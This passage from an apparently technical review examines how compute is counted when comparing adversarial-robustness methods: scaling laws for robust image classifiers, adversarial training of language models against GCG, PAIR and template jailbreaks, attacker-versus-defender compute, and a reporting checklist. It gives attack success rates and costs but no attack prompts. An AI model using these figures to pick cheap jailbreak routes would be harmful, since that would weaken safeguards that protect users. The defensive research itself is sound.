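| Input gradient as 4ND | 17 |
| R2D2's total divided by new attacks, not training examples | 90 |
| Cached prefixes for both methods | about 2.5 |

### Scaling laws for robust image classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs to work out how robustness depends on model size, the number of training images and the quality of those images, most of which came from image generators. For images of perfect quality, one of their formulas is

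$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Minimising the loss $L$ for a fixed budget of $C = 7{,}822ND$ FLOPs gives an optimal $N$ proportional to $C^{0.48}$ and an optimal $D$ proportional to $C^{0.52}$, so model size and number of images should grow at about the same rate.

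These exponents don't depend on the FLOP count assigned to an input gradient. Every run used ten attack steps and the same loss, so the higher count would raise every budget by 37%, from 27 forward passes per training step to 37, and the constant from 7,822 to about 10,700. Problems arise only when someone mixes the two conventions. A reader who measured a budget with the higher count but kept the constant of 7,822 would choose a model 16% too large and 18% too many images.

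Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robustness of the previous best method with 20% fewer training FLOPs, mainly by training a smaller model on more images. The choice of convention also doesn't change this saving, because they kept the earlier method's attack and loss, so the number of FLOPs assigned to a gradient cancels out when the two methods are compared.

The FLOP count covers only the training loop, so it leaves out the compute used to generate the images. The best generators used by Bartoldson and colleagues take 18 to 20 steps per image, each with at least one forward pass of the generator, while training on the image takes 27 forward passes of the classifier. Suppose a model with half the parameters trains on 1.6 times as many images, which saves 20% of the training compute. If each image is new, the saving disappears once generating an image takes as much compute as nine forward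 passes of the larger classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues spread the compute for generating images over many runs, as a laboratory can do with a pool of attacks.

Reaching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images is estimated to take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That would take 25,000 H100 GPUs about 3,000 years. Using the higher FLOP count per gradient would raise the estimate to $1.4\times10^{30}$, which hardly changes the conclusion.

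The fitted curve affects the conclusion far more than the choice of convention does. With the published parameters, which are rounded, accuracy under attack reaches about 88.7% at $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly one percentage point below the 89.8% at which it levels off. The best model at $10^{30}$ FLOPs would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on 45 trillion images. The curve levels off below the human accuracy of 90.5%, an estimate based on three members of the research team.

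Each tenfold increase in compute closes only about 24% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If the ceiling were half a percentage point lower, reaching 88.7% would take about 250 times as much compute. If it were half a point higher, it would take about one-thirtieth as much. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted gives a ceiling of about 86.8%, in which case no amount of compute would reach 88.7%. The $10^{30}$ figure therefore depends heavily on the estimated ceiling, but in every case scaling current methods is an impractical route to human-level robustness.

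In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from 320 models. They divided their compute range into 19 parts, took the most robust model in each, and found that accuracy rose as a small power of compute.

The convention for counting backward passes could affect this slope, because the runs used between one and ten attack steps and every backward pass was counted as two forward passes. For plain PGD training, that overstates compute by 20% with one step and 43% with ten. If all the lowest-compute runs used one step and all the highest-compute runs used ten, a reported 100-fold range of compute would really be 84-fold. The slope would then be about 4% steeper, and returns to compute would still be small.

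The two papers also differ on how much compute the TRADES loss adds to plain PGD training. With ten attack steps, it adds 8% according to Debenedetti and colleagues, but 17% based on Bartoldson and colleagues' count. With one step, the figures are 30% and 80%. The difference could change which loss looks better at a given budget, but it is unlikely to alter the overall trend.

The papers disagree mainly in their extrapolations. A power law for accuracy has no ceiling and eventually predicts more than 100%, while the formula with $E$ levels off. Both can describe the existing runs, but their predictions differ greatly for budgets a billion times larger.

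### Do larger models train more efficiently?

Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more FLOPs to reach the same robustness is much more secure than their finding that larger models need fewer rounds.

The amount of training in a round varies with model size. The number of GCG steps per attack rises from 8 to 64 over a run, and larger models have shorter runs, from 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model to five for the largest. In the fifth round, the largest model trains on 64-step attacks, while the smallest trains on attacks of about 13 steps. Larger models may need fewer rounds partly because their rounds contain stronger attacks.

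No plausible convention would reverse the FLOP result for the largest and smallest models. The largest has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and one round of its attack search takes about 13 times as much compute as all 60 rounds on the smallest.

Whether larger models look more robust than smaller ones can depend on whether compute is measured in FLOPs or as a share of pretraining. After adversarial training using 0.001% of pretraining compute, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones. But an equal share gives the largest Pythia model about 1,500 times as many FLOPs as the smallest, and at equal FLOPs larger models look worse. The share is useful to a developer who sets aside a fixed fraction of each model's budget for safety, while FLOPs are more useful to someone choosing which size of model to train.

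Calculating the share also requires knowing the pretraining compute. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, but the exact number for each size of Qwen2.5 isn't public. Howe and colleagues assume 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others, based on the pattern in the previous generation. If every size actually used 18 trillion, the larger models' shares would fall by 42% and the smallest model's share would stay the same. This could reverse a comparison between the smallest model and a larger one if their shares differ by less than a factor of 1.7, but it wouldn't affect comparisons among the larger models.

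### Attackers against defenders

Howe and colleagues also compare the compute spent on adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attack compute against training compute is below 1 for every model size they studied. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own, so the attacker gains if both double.

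Attack compute is plotted per example and defence compute per training run, but this difference doesn't affect the slope of the curve. Multiplying the attack figures by a fixed number of examples only moves the curve up, and dividing both axes by pretraining compute only moves it diagonally.

The denominators affect any claim about which side uses more compute. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average to succeed once, so each success takes about 50 times the plotted compute. The defender trains the model once, however many people attack it. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend across model sizes continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. Changing the denominators wouldn't alter that trend, but it would change the model size at which attack and defense take equal compute.

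Leaving out the defender's attack search could reverse the result about doubling. When a one-billion-parameter model trains for eight rounds, cumulative search compute grows 21-fold from the end of the first round to the end of the last, because the attacks get longer. Compute for the weight updates grows only eightfold. A slope of 0.8 with the search included would become about 1.2 without it, and the defender would appear to gain when both sides double their compute.

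Howe and colleagues note that adversarial training in latent space needs less compute to find attacks than GCG, and that it might change the slopes in the defender's favour. To do that, the percentage of compute saved would have to grow with the budget, or the training would have to make each additional FLOP more effective. Saving the same percentage at every budget would only move the curve sideways.

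### When the judge is part of the bill

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the choice of how to count GCG's backward pass changes the compute counted for a step by at most 5%. Their decision to include the judge model has a much larger effect.

One paper compares how much compute an attacker needs for a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The published figures suggest that a larger model gives far more protection against GCG than against an attack with fixed templates. But the compute for each attempt includes about 8 trillion FLOPs for the judge, whatever the size of the target. The last column subtracts that amount.

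| Attack | 0.5B model, trillion FLOPs | 7B model, trillion FLOPs | Growth | Approximate growth without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 30 times |
| Fixed templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 30 times |

Without the judge, compute grows by about the same factor for both attacks. The larger target has about 15 times as many parameters and takes about two attempts instead of one.

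An attacker who can recognise a useful answer doesn't need the judge that an automated attack uses to decide when to stop. Separate evidence still suggests that model size helps more against GCG than against the template attack. With ten attempts, GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the 7B model, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

### What should a comparison hold equal?

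A method that uses less compute may also give less protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues' method uses 16% less compute than LAT, but GCG's success rate on movie reviews is 15%, compared with 2% for LAT. With 100 test examples, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 9–23% and 1–7%, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of examples, although another training run might give different rates.

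One solution is to compare the methods at equal robustness, by choosing a target attack success rate and comparing the compute each method needs to reach it. LAT could give up some robustness to save compute, for example by using six attack steps instead of eight. It would then take 36.1NT per example, almost the same as the 36.4NT published for the other method. If GCG succeeded less than 15% of the time against this version of LAT, LAT would be the better choice at that compute. He et al. don't report this test.

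We can't compare the compute that methods need to reach the same robustness if one of them never reaches it. In a task where Pythia-1.4B checks whether two passwords match, the GCG attack succeeded 88% of the time after LAT, 52% after the proposed method and 4% after R2D2. If the target is an attack success rate of at most 10%, we can't tell from these results how much compute either latent method (LAT or the proposed method) would need.

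When an attack never reaches the target success rate, Ehghaghi and colleagues record its compute as infinite. This can hide differences between attacks. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached a 50% success rate, so both had infinite compute, even though PAIR's average success rate per FLOP was seven times GCG's.

Another approach is to give both methods the same total compute budget and compare their robustness. The budget has to cover the whole run, including any search outside the training steps. He and colleagues chose the number of R2D2 rounds for each model based on their available compute. They say that more rounds might make the model more robust, so their R2D2 results partly reflect when they stopped.

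Even at equal compute, the split between model size and data matters. Bartoldson and colleagues used the training budget of the previous best image classifier to train a model less than a third the size on more images, and gained about one percentage point of accuracy under attack. If two methods differ by a point at one model size, choosing a better size for the weaker one could close the gap.

Plotting robustness at several budgets shows whether the better method depends on the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional safety training. Under PAIR, the original model was more robust at low attack budgets and the safety-trained one at higher budgets, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either.

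Curves for training methods take more work because each point needs at least one training run. If a researcher plots the best result at each budget, the curves can also favour the method with more runs, because 30 runs give more chances of a good result than five.

He et al. chose LAT's attack layer and attack size separately for each model, but used the same attack size for CAT on all three. CAT might have done better if it had also been tuned for each model.

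Their own method may also have room to improve. With Llama, they tested four ranks for the ReFT adapter:

| Adapter rank | GCG success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 94% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 32 | 56% |
| 64 | 15% |

The rank has almost no effect on compute, because even the largest of these adapters contains less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. The success rate was still falling steeply at rank 64, the highest tested, so a higher rank might bring the method closer to LAT at nearly the same compute.

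The choice of dataset can matter as much as tuning. On spam detection with Pythia, GCG attacks succeeded 29% of the time after LAT and 8% after the proposed method. On movie reviews, LAT had the lower attack success rate.

### A reporting checklist

The first column of the table lists the information a reader needs to check a compute comparison. The other two columns give that information for LAT and the proposed method on Llama-3.1-8B with movie reviews.

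| What to report | LAT | ReFT adapter with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dense-equivalent FLOPs per 512-token example | Same |
| Parameter count | 7.5 billion, without the output layer | Same for the main model; unclear for the surrogate |
| Attack | 8 steps at layer 4 | 8 steps at layer 4 |
| Passes outside the attack | 3 forward, 2 full backward | 2 forward, 2 backward as far as layer 8 |
| Compute with input gradient as 2ND | 167 trillion | 140 trillion |
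| Compute with input gradient as 4ND | 219 trillion | 192 trillion |
| Compute outside the training steps | None | Scoring the neurons once; amount not stated |
| Number of training steps | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tuning | Sweep over layer and attack size; number of runs not stated | Not stated |
| Robustness | GCG succeeds on 2% | GCG succeeds on 15% |
| Strength of the test | 10 GCG steps, 100 examples | Same |
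| Measured time | Not reported for Llama | Not reported for Llama |

The proposed method saves 16% of the compute per example with the lower FLOP count for gradients and 13% with the higher one, so this convention has little effect on the comparison. The number of training steps, which is missing, could have a much larger effect. If the proposed method needed 20% more steps than LAT, its saving would disappear with the lower FLOP count.
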